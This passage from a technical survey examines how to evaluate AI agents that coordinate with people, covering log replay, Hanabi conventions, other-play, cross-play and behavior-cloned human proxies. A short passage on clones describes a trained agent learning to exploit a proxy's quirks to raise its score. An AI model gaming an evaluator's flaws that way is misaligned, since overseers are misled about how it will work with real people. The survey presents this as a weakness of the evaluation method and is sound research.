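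More recordings only bring the three estimates closer to 0.64, and the average weight of 1 does not reveal the problem. An evaluator might even take the agreement between the methods as confirmation that the estimates are right.

Small changes in behavior can matter more in a long task. Suppose that the reweighting is exact or the proxy is a perfect copy of the people in the log, so that nothing else can go wrong. If the person's probabilities shift by at most ε at each of T timesteps, the error is at most

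R × [1 − (1 − ε)^T]

where R is again the difference between the highest and lowest possible returns. This is the departure bound with the person departing from the log instead of the agent, and it is just as loose for long games. The actual error will usually be far below the limit, since most changes in what a cook does cost little, but the log can't show how far below.

People may act differently with an AI than with the logged teammate because they believe it is an AI, because they expect it to be better or worse at the task, or because of something they learned in earlier episodes. These causes overlap. For example, a person who is told that their teammate is a program may expect it to be clumsy.

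### Experiments that change the label

Dvorak and colleagues' experiment isolates the effect of the label well, because people chose before seeing anything their partner did. Across the five games, expected payoffs were 6% lower when people responded to ChatGPT, with losses ranging from 3% to 10%. People trusted the AI less and offered it less money, even though another participant received whatever it earned. One weakness is that everyone made their choices for the human and AI partners side by side, which may have encouraged them to treat the two differently.

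Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, found no such effect in groups. They put three people and a program in each group, and told 114 participants that the fourth player was human and 122 that it was an AI. The program followed the same rules in both conditions. In each of ten rounds, the players received 100 tokens and decided how many to put in a shared pot, which the game multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally. Average contributions differed by 0.4 tokens between the conditions, with a 90% interval from about 4 tokens less with the AI label to 3 tokens more. This interval is probably too narrow, because the analysis doesn't account for people in the same group influencing each other.

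The players saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell what the program had contributed or respond to it specifically. In a two-player cooking game, players can easily see who did what. The result is therefore weak evidence that labels don't matter when a person works with one agent.

Labeling a teammate as an AI seemed to do considerable harm in a study with a physical task. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task*, Qin, Lee and Sajda (2025) had teams of three steer a spacecraft through rings in virtual reality, with each player controlling one kind of movement and seeing only part of the scene. In 12 teams, two participants believed that the third player was an AI called Alice, who was actually an expert human. These teams passed fewer rings than 10 teams with no supposed AI. The participants also talked less and moved their controls more often, although Alice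 moved hers about as often as the third player in the other teams did.

The result is more striking because the third player in the all-human teams was new to the task, so one would expect the teams with an expert to do better. But the teams differed in more than the label. The all-human teams took part in a separate phase of the study, and the researchers had trained the expert to behave consistently, which may have made Alice odd to talk to.

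Labeling a teammate as an AI can also make people more cooperative. *Trust in an AI Versus a Human Teammate* (Zhang, Chong and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments with chess puzzles and the design of trusses (load-bearing frames). People accepted a teammate's decisions more often when they believed it was an AI, but the label had no significant effect on the pair's joint performance. The research overview *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) describes a recurring "machine penalty" in cooperation but concludes that AI neither consistently strengthens nor weakens cooperation. An evaluator therefore can't correct a human-human log by subtracting a standard amount of cooperation.

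### Different responses to the same move

Accurately correcting the average rate of cooperation would still not be enough if people respond differently to particular moves. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) compares how people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with an AI and with another person. Each player gets 30 points a round if both cooperate and 17 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 37 and the other gets nothing. When the players could talk before every round, people cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the AI than with a human.

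Their strategies differed much more. With a human partner, the most common strategy was tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's previous move. By the experiment's estimate, 40% of people playing with a human used it, and nobody playing with the AI did. Of those playing with the AI, 40% cooperated whatever their partner did, compared with 15% of those playing with a human.

Suppose a tested agent defects once by mistake and cooperates from then on. A team earns 60 points in a round when both players cooperate and 37 when only one defects. The team loses 23 points if the partner always cooperates, and 46 if the partner plays tit-for-tat, because that partner retaliates in the next round. If the agent's real partners would ignore the mistake, a proxy that had learned tit-for-tat from a human-human log would make the loss look twice as large as it is.

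The experiment is weaker evidence about the effect of labels than about human-AI play as a whole, because an AI and a person also say and do different things. It would also be hard to tell tit-for-tat from unconditional cooperation if the AI rarely defected, because the two strategies look identical until the partner defects.

### Belief and fact

A person who doesn't know that their teammate is an AI can't react to that fact. In *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), participants correctly identified undisclosed AI teammates 30.8% of the time and mistook human teammates for AI 27.6% of the time, so they could barely tell the two apart. Dvorak and colleagues found that people who couldn't tell whether a human or ChatGPT was deciding behaved much as they did with a human, even though they expected others to use the AI. A human-human log may therefore be a better guide to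 how people treat an AI agent when they don't know it is an AI than when they do.

People can also behave differently with an AI without violating the assumption. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) randomly assigned 2,234 people a human or an AI partner for writing advertisements, without telling them which. Those with an AI sent 56% more messages and made 73% fewer direct edits to the text. But the AI worked differently from a person, for example by inserting whole passages at once, so people were responding to a different history. They might have edited just as little with a human who worked that way.

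Ju and Aral also asked participants afterwards whether they thought their partner was an AI. Those who recognized an AI partner had talked more about the task and less about personal matters. The belief could have caused this difference, but people who talk mainly about the task might be better at spotting an AI.

### Expectations of the agent

People's predictions about a teammate affect whether they signal, wait or retaliate. In *The effect of attachment and environmental manipulations on cooperative behavior*, people cooperated more with a human than with a computer in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In interviews afterwards, some said they could influence the human but not the computer, which they thought was answering at random. In fact, the computer was playing tit-for-tat in 80% of the rounds, so their choices did influence it.

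People's expectations about a partner can also change what they mean. *Spontaneous perspective-taking in real-time language comprehension* cites earlier experiments in which people were more likely to give and interpret spatial directions from their own point of view when their partner was a computer. If two players face each other, one may therefore use "the pot on the left" for a different pot when speaking to an AI than when speaking to a person. A proxy fitted to conversations between people would use the phrase for the wrong pot when paired with an AI.

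Agents can benefit from accounting for such expectations. *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (2024) reports a task in which a person and an agent move through separate environments and score only if both reach the same kind of goal. With 300 recruited participants, agents trained on a model of what people believe about the AI's intentions did significantly better than agents trained only on a model of people's behavior. This suggests that a proxy without beliefs omits something that affects the score, though it doesn't show how people's beliefs vary between agents.

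### What a hint means in Hanabi

Hanabi lets researchers measure how much players infer from a partner's choices beyond the literal content of a message. The deck has 50 cards in five colors, with ten cards in each color: three 1s, two each of 2, 3 and 4, and one 5. The team tries to build a stack of each color from 1 to 5. In a two-player game, each player holds five cards that only the other can see. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or gives a hint by naming a color or number and pointing to every matching card in the partner's hand. Each hint uses one of the team's eight hint tokens, and each discard recovers one. The team loses one of its three lives when a played card fits no stack, and the game ends when it loses the last one.

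A hint that a card is blue doesn't literally convey that the card is safe to play. But regular players have conventions, such as hinting only at cards that the team will eventually play. For each card played, Fukushima and colleagues calculated the probability of failure for someone who used only the literal hints and the visible cards. The *convention gap* is

average calculated probability of failure − actual failure rate

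For example, suppose hints have shown that a card is red or blue and not a 1. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3, so only the red 2 and the blue 4 would fit. If eight unseen cards match the hints and three of them would fit, the calculated probability of failure is 5/8, or 62.5%. If a group of players fails on 20% of such plays, its gap is 42.5 percentage points.

The full collection contains 100,545 plays: 9,017 from games between people, 29,049 from games between a person and an AI, and 62,479 from simulated games between programs. People made 15,472 of the plays in the human-AI games, and the AIs made the other 13,577. The main comparison uses only the human plays from those games.

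| Who played the card | Plays | Calculated failure | Actual failure | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person with a person | 9,017 | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| Person with an AI | 15,472 | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
| Program with a program | 62,479 | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |

The programs' gap is near zero partly because the literal information had already shown that 82% of the cards they played were safe, and such plays can't contribute to the gap. Weighting participants equally, so that the two who played most don't dominate, lowers the gap in the human-AI games only slightly, to 14.6 points.

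The smaller gap with AI partners in the table could come entirely from less informative hints, rather than from people trusting an AI's hints less than a person's. Fukushima and colleagues prove that, with a fair shuffle and players who use only what the game shows them, the gap in a large sample is zero unless the partner's choices carry extra information, however the player interprets hints.

The three AI partners differed in this way. Two of them, Full and Intentional, chose hints according to what they wanted the person to do. The third, Outer, only supplied missing information. The cards that Outer pointed to were playable 43.5% of the time, compared with 57.4% for Full and 59.3% for Intentional. When people played a card immediately after a hint, they failed 30.8% of the time with Outer but about 8% of the time with the other two. A person who always treated a hint as a request to play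 would produce this pattern without changing their behavior. All 22 people who had played at least three games with each of Full and Outer also had a larger gap with Full, by an average of about 20 points.

Cards that no hint had pointed to made up about 5% of people's plays with both human and AI partners, so people were apparently willing to take this kind of risk with either. The habit transferred badly to AI partners. Human pairs failed on 22.3% of these plays, well below the 68.5% predicted from the literal information, while people with an AI partner failed on 84.3%, above the predicted 72.2%.

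People preferred to play recently hinted cards with both human and AI partners. Each extra turn since the last hint reduced the odds of playing a card by about 23% with a human partner and 32% with an AI. One would expect such a difference if the stable-policy assumption failed, but different people produced the two logs. The human pairs came from a website with its own published conventions, while the typical participant in the human-AI study played only two games. Players on the website may also have used chat or other information that the log doesn't contain.

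*The Convention Gap* shows that success with one partner doesn't carry over to another, and that people's habits can be part of the reason. It can't show that the same person, after the same history, would act differently with an AI. Testing this would require randomly assigning similar players to human and AI partners and comparing their choices in matching situations.

### Using a log of people with AI

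One answer is to collect logs of people interacting with an AI. In the word-matching game, a log of people choosing for ChatGPT would have given the correct 0.57. Such logs solve the problem of the label, which is the easiest part to fix, as long as people have the same beliefs about the logged AI and the one being evaluated.

Such a log still comes from an earlier agent. The human-AI Hanabi games come from a 2017 study of three programs that followed handwritten rules. Someone who has learned to play whatever card Full hints at will do badly with Outer, at least at first. Reweighting can adjust for the new agent's different hints, but not for habits people formed before the recording began.

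Suppose people judge a program's signals by counting how many were right, and rely on them once the share reaches 80%. We can represent a newcomer's open mind by starting their count with one imaginary correct signal and one imaginary wrong one. If the tested agent is always right, the newcomer starts relying on it after three signals, when the count is 4 out of 5. A person who has already seen an older agent give nine correct signals and nine wrong ones starts at 10 out of 20 and needs 30 correct signals to reach 40 out of 50. This person still wouldn't rely on the tested agent after seeing the same three signals in the same game as the newcomer.

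The assumption would hold again if the history included every AI the person had ever used, but no log contains that. A log of newcomers would make this agent look better than it would be with experienced users, and a log made after people had used good agents for years might also make it look better than it is.

Habits can also change within a study. In the spacecraft task, Qin and colleagues found no significant difference between the two kinds of team in the first session, but clear ones in the second and third. A log of first sessions could have missed the effect. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) had 241 people play four Hanabi games with each of two bots and excluded the first game with each bot from its analysis. That is sensible for comparing bots after some practice, but it would give the wrong answer for an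 agent that people meet only once. Fukushima and colleagues tried to estimate how the gap changed with experience of an AI partner, but only 10 participants had played enough games with any one AI, and their model gave no usable result.

It is less clear how quickly people's general attitudes to AI change. Dvorak and colleagues found that earlier experience with ChatGPT did not significantly reduce the losses in their games, which counts against the idea that the label effect wears off with familiarity. But they compared people at a single point in time, when everyone was dealing with the same generation of AI. The losses were larger among people who found the AI's decisions hard to predict, so people might respond differently to a more predictable agent.

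People in a human-AI log aren't always trying to do the task. Some of the Overcooked participants were testing the agent's limits. Most were also paid to keep playing, whereas a user who dislikes an agent can often stop using it. Siu and colleagues found that the team's score only weakly predicted which bot people preferred. Measures such as how varied a bot's actions were and how well it played with other bots predicted this better. The study didn't measure whether people quit, but if users do leave agents they dislike, those who remain will differ from the people in the log, and a high score won't necessarily keep the others from leaving.

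## What ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination demand beyond a good score on the log

Ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination involve partners the agent has never met, but a log contains only the people who took part. That would be a limitation even if those people would treat the tested agent exactly as they treated the logged teammate. Both problems also require skills, such as changing a partner's mind, that a recording may not be able to test.

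### One agent, many teams

Stone and colleagues proposed a test of ad hoc teamwork that needs a range of tasks, a pool of possible teammates and a minimum score. The evaluator draws a random task, then draws a team expected to reach the minimum score on it. The tested agent replaces a random member, and the evaluator records the team's score. A rival agent then takes the same place in the same team. After many rounds, the agent with the higher total is the better ad hoc teammate.

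Stone and colleagues write this as a procedure with two running totals. As an average, it is

score(agent) = E[ s(agent + rest of the team, task) ]

where s is the team's score and E averages over tasks, teams and the member who leaves. In a two-player task, only one partner h is left after the swap. If p(h) is how often that partner comes up, the average for a single task is

score(agent) = Σ_h p(h) × J(agent, h)

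*Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Hammond, Craggs et al., 2024) uses this form with partners the agent didn't train with. It has the agent play in each position and averages the results, which matters in kitchens where the two cooks can reach different things.

The live score is the same average, with p(h) describing the people the agent will work with. A log replaces p(h) with q(h), the share of recorded episodes in which person h is the partner. It therefore fixes both who the partners are and how much each one counts. The difference between the replay score and the live score splits into two sums:

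J_replay − J_live = Σ_h q(h) × [J_replay(agent, h) − J(agent, h)] + Σ_h [q(h) − p(h)] × J(agent, h)

The sum containing J_replay arises because recorded people can't react. The sum containing q(h) − p(h) depends only on who is in the log, so it would remain even if the recorded people could react perfectly.

An evaluator can correct for kinds of partner that appear too often or too rarely in the log by giving some people more weight, but reweighting cannot add a kind that is missing. If 10% of the agent's future partners are of a missing kind and the log represents the rest correctly, the score can be wrong by up to a tenth of the range of possible returns.

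Stone and colleagues also want an agent to make up for what its team lacks. In their robot soccer example, a good ad hoc player takes over the goal if its team has no goalkeeper, and goes for the ball more often if its teammates are weak. An agent tested on a log of well-organized teams has little chance to show that it can adapt in these ways.

### The lever game

Hu and colleagues explain zero-shot coordination with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers without seeing the other's choice. The team scores only if both pull the same lever, earning 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Suppose everyone in a log pulls lever 3, one of the nine.

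| Tested agent | Recorded partner, who pulls lever 3 | Partner who picks evenly among the nine | Partner who pulls the 0.9 lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pulls lever 3 | 1 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Picks evenly among the nine | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Always pulls the 0.9 lever | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

The agent that always pulls lever 3 gets a perfect score on the log, but only 1/9, or about 0.11, with a partner who picks evenly among the nine levers. Both players pull at the same moment, so the recorded people had nothing to react to, and the whole error of 0.89 comes from which partners are in the log. The usual warning signs don't appear because the agent never departs from what the logged teammates did, so every importance weight is 1 and the entire log is usable.

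Hu and colleagues argue that strangers should pull the 0.9 lever. The other nine levers are indistinguishable, so two people who can't talk beforehand have no way to agree on one. The 0.9 lever stands out, and if both players notice this and pull it, they earn 0.9.

Their training method, *other-play*, finds this answer automatically. The usual method, *self-play*, trains the two halves of a team together and looks for the policies π₁ and π₂ with the highest J(π₁, π₂). Other-play instead maximizes

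E_φ[ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ]

where φ is a random relabeling that leaves the game's rules and payoffs unchanged. In the lever game, the relabelings shuffle the nine equal levers and leave the 0.9 lever where it is. A team that agrees on lever 3 earns 1 in self-play. After a shuffle, however, the partner's "lever 3" could be any of the nine, so the team earns 1/9 on average. A team that agrees on the 0.9 lever earns 0.9 after every shuffle.

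Hu and colleagues trained agents with self-play and other-play, using 30 random seeds. The self-play agents scored 1 with the partners they had trained with but failed with independently trained ones. The other-play agents scored 0.9 with both kinds of partner.

"'Other-Play' for Zero-Shot Coordination" also proves that if one designer uses other-play, the partner's designer can't do better than to use it too. The proof assumes that the levers carry no labels the players could use to coordinate. The 0.9 lever still isn't a safe choice with every partner, since it earns nothing with one who picks among the other nine.

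In Hanabi, the relabelings are the 120 ways of rearranging the five colors, because the rules treat all colors alike. Hammond and colleagues apply such relabelings to their test partners, which effectively gives them more partners. An evaluator could do the same with recorded Hanabi games by swapping two colors throughout. This would expose an agent that relies on what people mean by "red" in particular, but it wouldn't add a person whose play differs in more than color. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) extends other-play to learned equivalences that go beyond relabeling.

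### Self-play and cross-play

Evaluators can use a simple test called *cross-play*, pairing agents from separate training runs, to find out whether agents rely on private conventions. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods to play Hanabi, which has a maximum score of 25. The basic method was the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then the best reinforcement learning method for the game.

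| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | Share of the score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 89% |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 36% |
| SAD with practice at judging cards | 24.09 | 17.65 | 27% |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 8% |

The self-play scores differ by less than 0.2 points, so you can't tell from them that one method produces agents that fail completely with each other. In one pair of SAD agents, the first hinted at a color to tell its partner to discard a card, but the second took the hint as a request to play a different card.

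The last column uses a measure from Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Off-Team Learning*:

gap = 100 × (self-play score − cross-play score) / self-play score

Cui and colleagues restrict the term "zero-shot coordination" to cross-play between agents trained independently with the same algorithm. Zero-shot coordination in this sense is a property of a training method, so a single agent's score with recorded people can't measure it.

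A high cross-play score doesn't guarantee success with people either. Hu and colleagues had 20 members of a board game club play one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed only in random seed, but it averaged 9.15 with people. The other-play agent averaged 15.75 and did better on 15 of the 20 decks, with two ties. The teams lost all their lives in 85% of games with the self-play agent and 45% with the other-play agent. Even the other-play agent scored far lower with people than with other programs. Hu and colleagues consider good cross-play necessary but not sufficient for playing well with people.

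Testing an agent on the log it learned from resembles self-play, because the agent and its partners already share conventions. Carroll and colleagues avoided part of this problem by splitting their log, but both halves came from the same group of people, so their test couldn't measure how well the agent would do with people who have different habits.

### When the log has the right convention

One objection is that people's conventions are exactly what an agent should learn. A self-driving car, for example, has to drive on the same side of the road as everyone else, even though the choice of side is arbitrary. Hu and colleagues accept this principle, writing that if we could accurately predict what people will do in any situation, coordinating with them would reduce to finding the best response.

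The objection is correct when the agent's future partners share the recorded convention and also follow it with an AI. If the agent will work only in a community where everyone pulls lever 3, then 1 is the right live score, and the other-play agent would earn nothing there. People also coordinate using labels and shared experiences, as in the word-matching game, which other-play is designed to ignore.

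*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) includes a game that illustrates how widespread a convention has to be. Alice sees whether a hidden animal is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess. The team gets 10 points if Bob is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal without losing points by turning a light on or leaving it off, or she can give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. Both players can also opt out for a small reward. "On means cat" and "on means dog" work equally well, provided Alice and Bob have the same one in mind.

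If a fraction c of partners share Alice's convention and the rest use the opposite one, signaling earns 10c − 10(1 − c) = 20c − 10 on average. Removing the wall always earns 10 − 5 = 5, so signaling is better only if c is above 75%. In a log where everyone uses "on means cat", an agent with the same convention scores 10, twice as much as one that removes the wall.

Even a small log can justify using the convention if its participants are unrelated. If only 75% of people used "on means cat", the probability that 11 unrelated people would all use it would be about 4% (0.75¹¹). Eleven games from one club would be much weaker evidence, because the members may have learned the convention from each other. The Overcooked log has about 11 games per kitchen, but "which way to go around" is only one of many things two cooks have to agree on.

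An agent's own sense of what is natural is a poor substitute for such evidence. Hayler and colleagues had language models play the game, and pairs of different models averaged well below the 5 points they could have earned by removing the wall. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro turned the light on for "cat" and GPT-5.2 read it as "dog". Both had reasoned that their choice was the natural one. When Hayler and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that its partner was a copy of itself, it removed the wall in only about 5% of games, down from about 75%. Instead, it always turned the light on, whichever animal it saw, so its partner could learn nothing from the light.

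More capable models don't reliably do better. GPT-5.6 Sol removes the wall far less often than GPT-5.2, although Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove it more often when they reason for longer.

Labels and payoffs can also favor different choices. In another version of the lever game, one lever is worth slightly more than the others (1.01 points) and a different one has a big red arrow on it. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff, but Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs. An agent could tell which lever to pull from a log of the people who will actually use them.

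Hayler and colleagues improved play in the cat-and-dog game by telling the models to avoid arbitrary conventions. The models then consistently removed the wall. But the same instruction worsened play in games where the players could have established a convention as they went along, because the models kept taking the safe option.

### Following a partner

Three skills help an agent work with an unfamiliar partner. It can *follow*, by fitting its actions to what the partner is doing. It can *adapt*, by learning about the partner over time and acting on what it learns. It can *lead*, by getting the partner to do something more useful.

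Hammond and colleagues use a two-round lever game in which two players earn 1 each time they pull the same one of ten levers. They see each other's first choice before making their second. Suppose a recorded pair pulled lever 3 in both rounds. The tested agent opens with lever 7, so the first round earns nothing. In the second round, it can follow by switching to lever 3, or lead by staying at lever 7, which succeeds only if its partner switches. If live partners switch half the time, both choices earn 0.5 on average. The replayed partner always stays at lever 3, so following earns 1 and leading earns 0.

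Replay is best at testing whether an agent can follow its partner's lead. When a replayed cook heads for the dishes, the agent can notice this and fetch an onion instead. An agent that does this with many different recorded cooks can evidently respond to what its partner is doing. Its score may still be too high, because a live partner might also make way at the same moment, as when two people in a corridor both step to the same side.

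### Adapting over time

An agent that adapts should do better the more it plays with the same person. To test this with a log, an evaluator could replay several of one person's games in a row and see whether the agent's score rises. The score could also rise because the recorded person was improving, so the evaluator would need to compare the agent with one that has no memory of earlier games.

A harder test is to swap partners in the middle of an episode. Recordings are poorly suited to this because the new partner's moves were recorded in a kitchen in a different state. For example, if the cook serves soup next in the recording, there has to be soup in the pot. A program can take over in any situation, and recent tests of this kind have used artificial partners.

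*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) introduces TALENTS, an agent that sorts partners into types. A model learns the types from games between programs, and the agent practices with each one. During a new game, every type predicts the partner's next action, and the agent updates its weight w_c on type c in two steps:

1. Multiply w_c by exp(−η × loss), where the loss is −log of the probability that type c gave to the partner's actual action and η controls the speed of learning. Then rescale the weights to add up to 1.
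2. Replace w_c with (1 − α)w_c + α/K, where K is the number of types and α is a small number.

The second step keeps the agent from becoming too sure of its partner's type. Suppose there are two types and η is 1. For 100 timesteps, type A gives each of the partner's actions a probability of 0.6 and type B gives it 0.3. Without the second step, the odds on A reach 2¹⁰⁰ to 1. If a type B partner then takes over and the probabilities reverse, the agent needs 101 timesteps to favor B. With the second step and α = 0.01, the odds on A level off at about 100 to 1, and the agent favors B after seven timesteps.

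In the experiment, an artificial partner with different preferences took over halfway through the game. The version of TALENTS without the second step did not update its estimate of the partner and earned less in the second half. When paired with unfamiliar artificial partners, the full version also did better than two other methods in three of four kitchens.

TALENTS also significantly outscored both methods in a live study with 119 people, but nobody swapped the human partners mid-game. The study therefore supports the method as a whole but doesn't show that people change strategy often enough for the second step to matter. The agent can be expected to handle new partners only if they behave somewhat like those it trained with.

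An agent may not need built-in partner types to adapt. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained Overcooked agents whose networks have a memory but no component designed to represent partners. The partners were programs that differed in how fast they could prepare ingredients and serve soup, and the agent could decide which of these jobs its partner did.

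At step 300 of a 600-step game, the researchers replaced a partner who was faster at preparing ingredients with one who was faster at serving. Soup production recovered, and the agent moved the new partner mainly to serving. The researchers could estimate a partner's speeds from the agent's memory, and their estimates improved as the game went on.

These estimates were much worse for agents that trained with the same variety of partners but couldn't choose the partners' jobs, worse even than for agents that had trained with only one partner. This suggests a drawback of training with replayed partners. The agent can't influence them either, so it may have little reason to learn what they are good at. But the experiment let some agents control the partner's job directly, which is far more influence than a cook normally has over a person, so it doesn't show how much influence is enough.

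A larger test, the benchmark by Jing and colleagues, had discouraging results. It examines *in-context reinforcement learning*, in which an agent is supposed to improve by using its interaction history, without further training. The agents learned from about 150 million timesteps of play with 80 artificial partners. They then played with new partners that followed handwritten rules, for 100 episodes each. The table gives average returns for three learning methods and an agent that acts at random.

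| Test | Algorithm Distillation | Decision-Pretrained Transformer | AMAGO-Offline | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New partners, familiar kitchens | 8.1 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 7.4 |
| New partners, new kitchens | 2.6 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 8.0 |

Scores for the first two methods stayed flat over the 100 episodes, and giving the agents a longer history or a larger network made little difference. The partners followed fixed rules, so the agents failed at an easier task than adapting to a person who is also adapting to them.

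Most of the points came from partners who could do the whole job alone. With the most capable partners in one kitchen, both methods and random actions scored 40.0. With the least capable partners in another kitchen, the two methods scored −18.0 and −23.4 because delivering the wrong soup loses points, while random actions scored 0. An average over partners can therefore look respectable even when the agent contributes nothing. The methods are compared mainly with random actions rather than with the best possible teammate for each partner, so it is unclear how much more a perfectly adaptive agent could have scored.

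### Leading a partner

Stone and colleagues describe a simple case of leading in which an expert and a learner take turns pulling the arms of a slot machine. The expert knows what each arm pays on average. The learner doesn't, and always pulls whichever of its available arms has paid best so far. The expert can't explain anything, but the learner sees the result of every pull.

Suppose arm A always pays 0.9 and only the expert can pull it. Arm B pays 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing, while arm C always pays 0.4. The learner has tried B once and got nothing, so it now pulls C. If the expert pulls B instead of A, the team loses 0.1 on average. But with probability 0.8, B pays out and the learner's average for B rises to 0.5, so the learner switches to B. Its next pull is then worth 0.8 on average instead of 0.4, so the expected gain from the demonstration is 0.8 × (0.8 − 0.4) =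 0.32.

A replayed learner would keep pulling C no matter what the expert did. The demonstration would seem to lose 0.1 points for no benefit, so an evaluator would prefer an expert who never teaches. *Teaching and leading an ad hoc teammate* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2013) develops the subject further.

An agent may be able to learn from a log how to lead, even though replay can't test whether it succeeds. In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Dragan and Levine (2023) trained Overcooked agents entirely on recordings of people playing together, without a simulator, and then had ten people play with the agents.

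In the first experiment, the recordings came from 20 games with the normal rules and five in which one player had an extra task the other didn't know about. The test changed the rules. In one kitchen, a soup earned double if the human delivered it, and in another, if it contained only tomatoes. So the agent had to get its partner to do something the recorded players had no particular reason to do.

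In the kitchen with the delivery bonus, the agent learned to put a plate on the counter near its partner and walk away to fetch more ingredients. In an example game, the person dropped an onion, picked up the plate and served the soup. Nobody in the log had used this whole trick, but some players had put down a plate they didn't need, and others had picked up a plate that was close by.

The training method, *offline reinforcement learning*, can join such fragments because it estimates how many points tend to follow each action in each situation. If having a plate near the partner often leads to a soup, that situation gets a high value. Actions that create it, such as putting the plate there, then get a high value too.

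The second experiment used recordings in which people had tried to influence each other. One player knew that tomato soups were worth double, while the other knew only that they were missing some information. Hong and colleagues trained an agent to estimate its partner's current strategy from recent moves. In an example game, the agent blocked the onions until its partner seemed to be going for tomatoes, then went back to its own work.

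Hong and colleagues collected 30 live games of 400 timesteps for each method in each kitchen. In the first experiment, offline reinforcement learning scored higher than copying the recorded players, including a version that copied only the ten best recordings. In the second experiment, the agent that estimated its partner's strategy did best.

Only ten people took part, and each played with all the agents, so the size of these differences is uncertain. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the agents influencing people. Hong and colleagues considered whether their agents were simply better at their own part of the work, but their evidence against this was mainly example games. Counting how often people picked up a plate with and without the agent's prompting would have been stronger evidence.

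Replaying the log would have misrepresented the effect of leaving a plate for the partner. The recorded partner would have carried the onion to the pot as before, without picking up the plate, and the agent would have lost several timesteps by putting it there.

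## Partner models built from logs

A human proxy, a model of a human partner built from logs, might pick up the plate that the replayed partner ignores. Unlike replay or reweighting, it can also respond to actions that no logged teammate took, but its responses are only guesses about what a person would do.

### Cloning a player

Behavior cloning, in which a network learns to predict a person's next move, is the usual way to build a proxy. Carroll and colleagues built their Overcooked proxies in four steps:

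1. Split each two-player game into two records, one for each person's moves.
2. Describe every situation with 64 numbers, such as the player's own position and the distances to the other player, the nearest onion and the nearest pot.
3. Train a small neural network to give a probability to each of the six actions, using the −log p penalty from open-loop scoring.
4. To play, compute the 64 numbers for the current situation and draw an action from the network's probabilities.

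Cloning therefore amounts to searching for the model with the best open-loop score.

Carroll and colleagues trained five clones on each half of the log, using different random seeds. For each kitchen, they hand-picked one clone for training and one for testing. They preferred a test clone that scored slightly higher than the training clone, because they expected a real person to outplay an imitation. When paired with copies of themselves, most of the chosen clones did about as well as an average person in three kitchens. They did much worse in Forced Coordination, where neither player can deliver a soup alone, and in Counter Circuit, where the best plan is to pass onions across a counter.

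These clones have no memory because the 64 numbers describe only the present moment. A clone will put a fourth dish on the counter even after the agent has ignored three, whereas a person who had watched this happen might stop putting dishes there.

### Errors that grow

Suppose a clone makes a mistake with probability ε = 0.001 at each timestep, and that a mistake takes it somewhere so unfamiliar that it is useless for the rest of the game. The expected number of lost timesteps is

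[1 − (1 − ε)] + [1 − (1 − ε)²] + … + [1 − (1 − ε)^T]

which is about εT²/2 when mistakes are rare. In a game of 400 timesteps, the clone loses about 70 of them on average. In a game twice as long, it loses about 250. If the clone could recover from each mistake within five timesteps, it would lose only 2 and 4. People usually do recover, because they can look at an odd situation and work out what to do. A clone has only its examples, and a log of competent players contains few examples of recovery.

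The tested agent can also lead a clone into unfamiliar situations before the clone has made any mistakes. For example, a clone might pick an unhumanlike move 1% of the time in familiar situations and 30% of the time in unfamiliar ones. With a conventional agent that keeps the game familiar 95% of the time, the clone's overall rate would be 2.5%. With an unconventional agent that keeps it familiar only half the time, the rate would be 15.5%. Checking the clone against held-out recordings would give about 1% in both cases, because those recordings contain hardly any unfamiliar situations. A comparison between the two agents would then partly measure how badly the clone handles the unfamiliar situations that the second agent creates.

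An agent that trains with a clone may learn to seek out the clone's mistakes, since reinforcement learning favors anything that raises the score. If the clone always backs away when someone walks at it, the agent learns to keep walking forward, but real people may not move out of the way. A second clone trained on the other half of the log may have the same habit, so testing with it may not expose the problem.

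### The first Overcooked proxies

Carroll and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train agents through self-play, in a small population, or with a clone. They also tested the clone itself and two planning programs as teammates. As a benchmark, they trained one more agent directly with the test proxy.

When paired with the proxy, the self-play and population agents struggled to match even the clone. The agent trained with a clone did much better and came closer to the benchmark. It still fell short because the clone it trained with and the proxy are different models of the same group of players.

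The planners' results show how much those differences can matter. One planner computed near-optimal moves by assuming its partner would behave exactly like the training clone. When that assumption was wrong, the pair often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and earned little or nothing. This case is extreme because the planner and both clones always made the same move in the same situation, so they could not break the loop.

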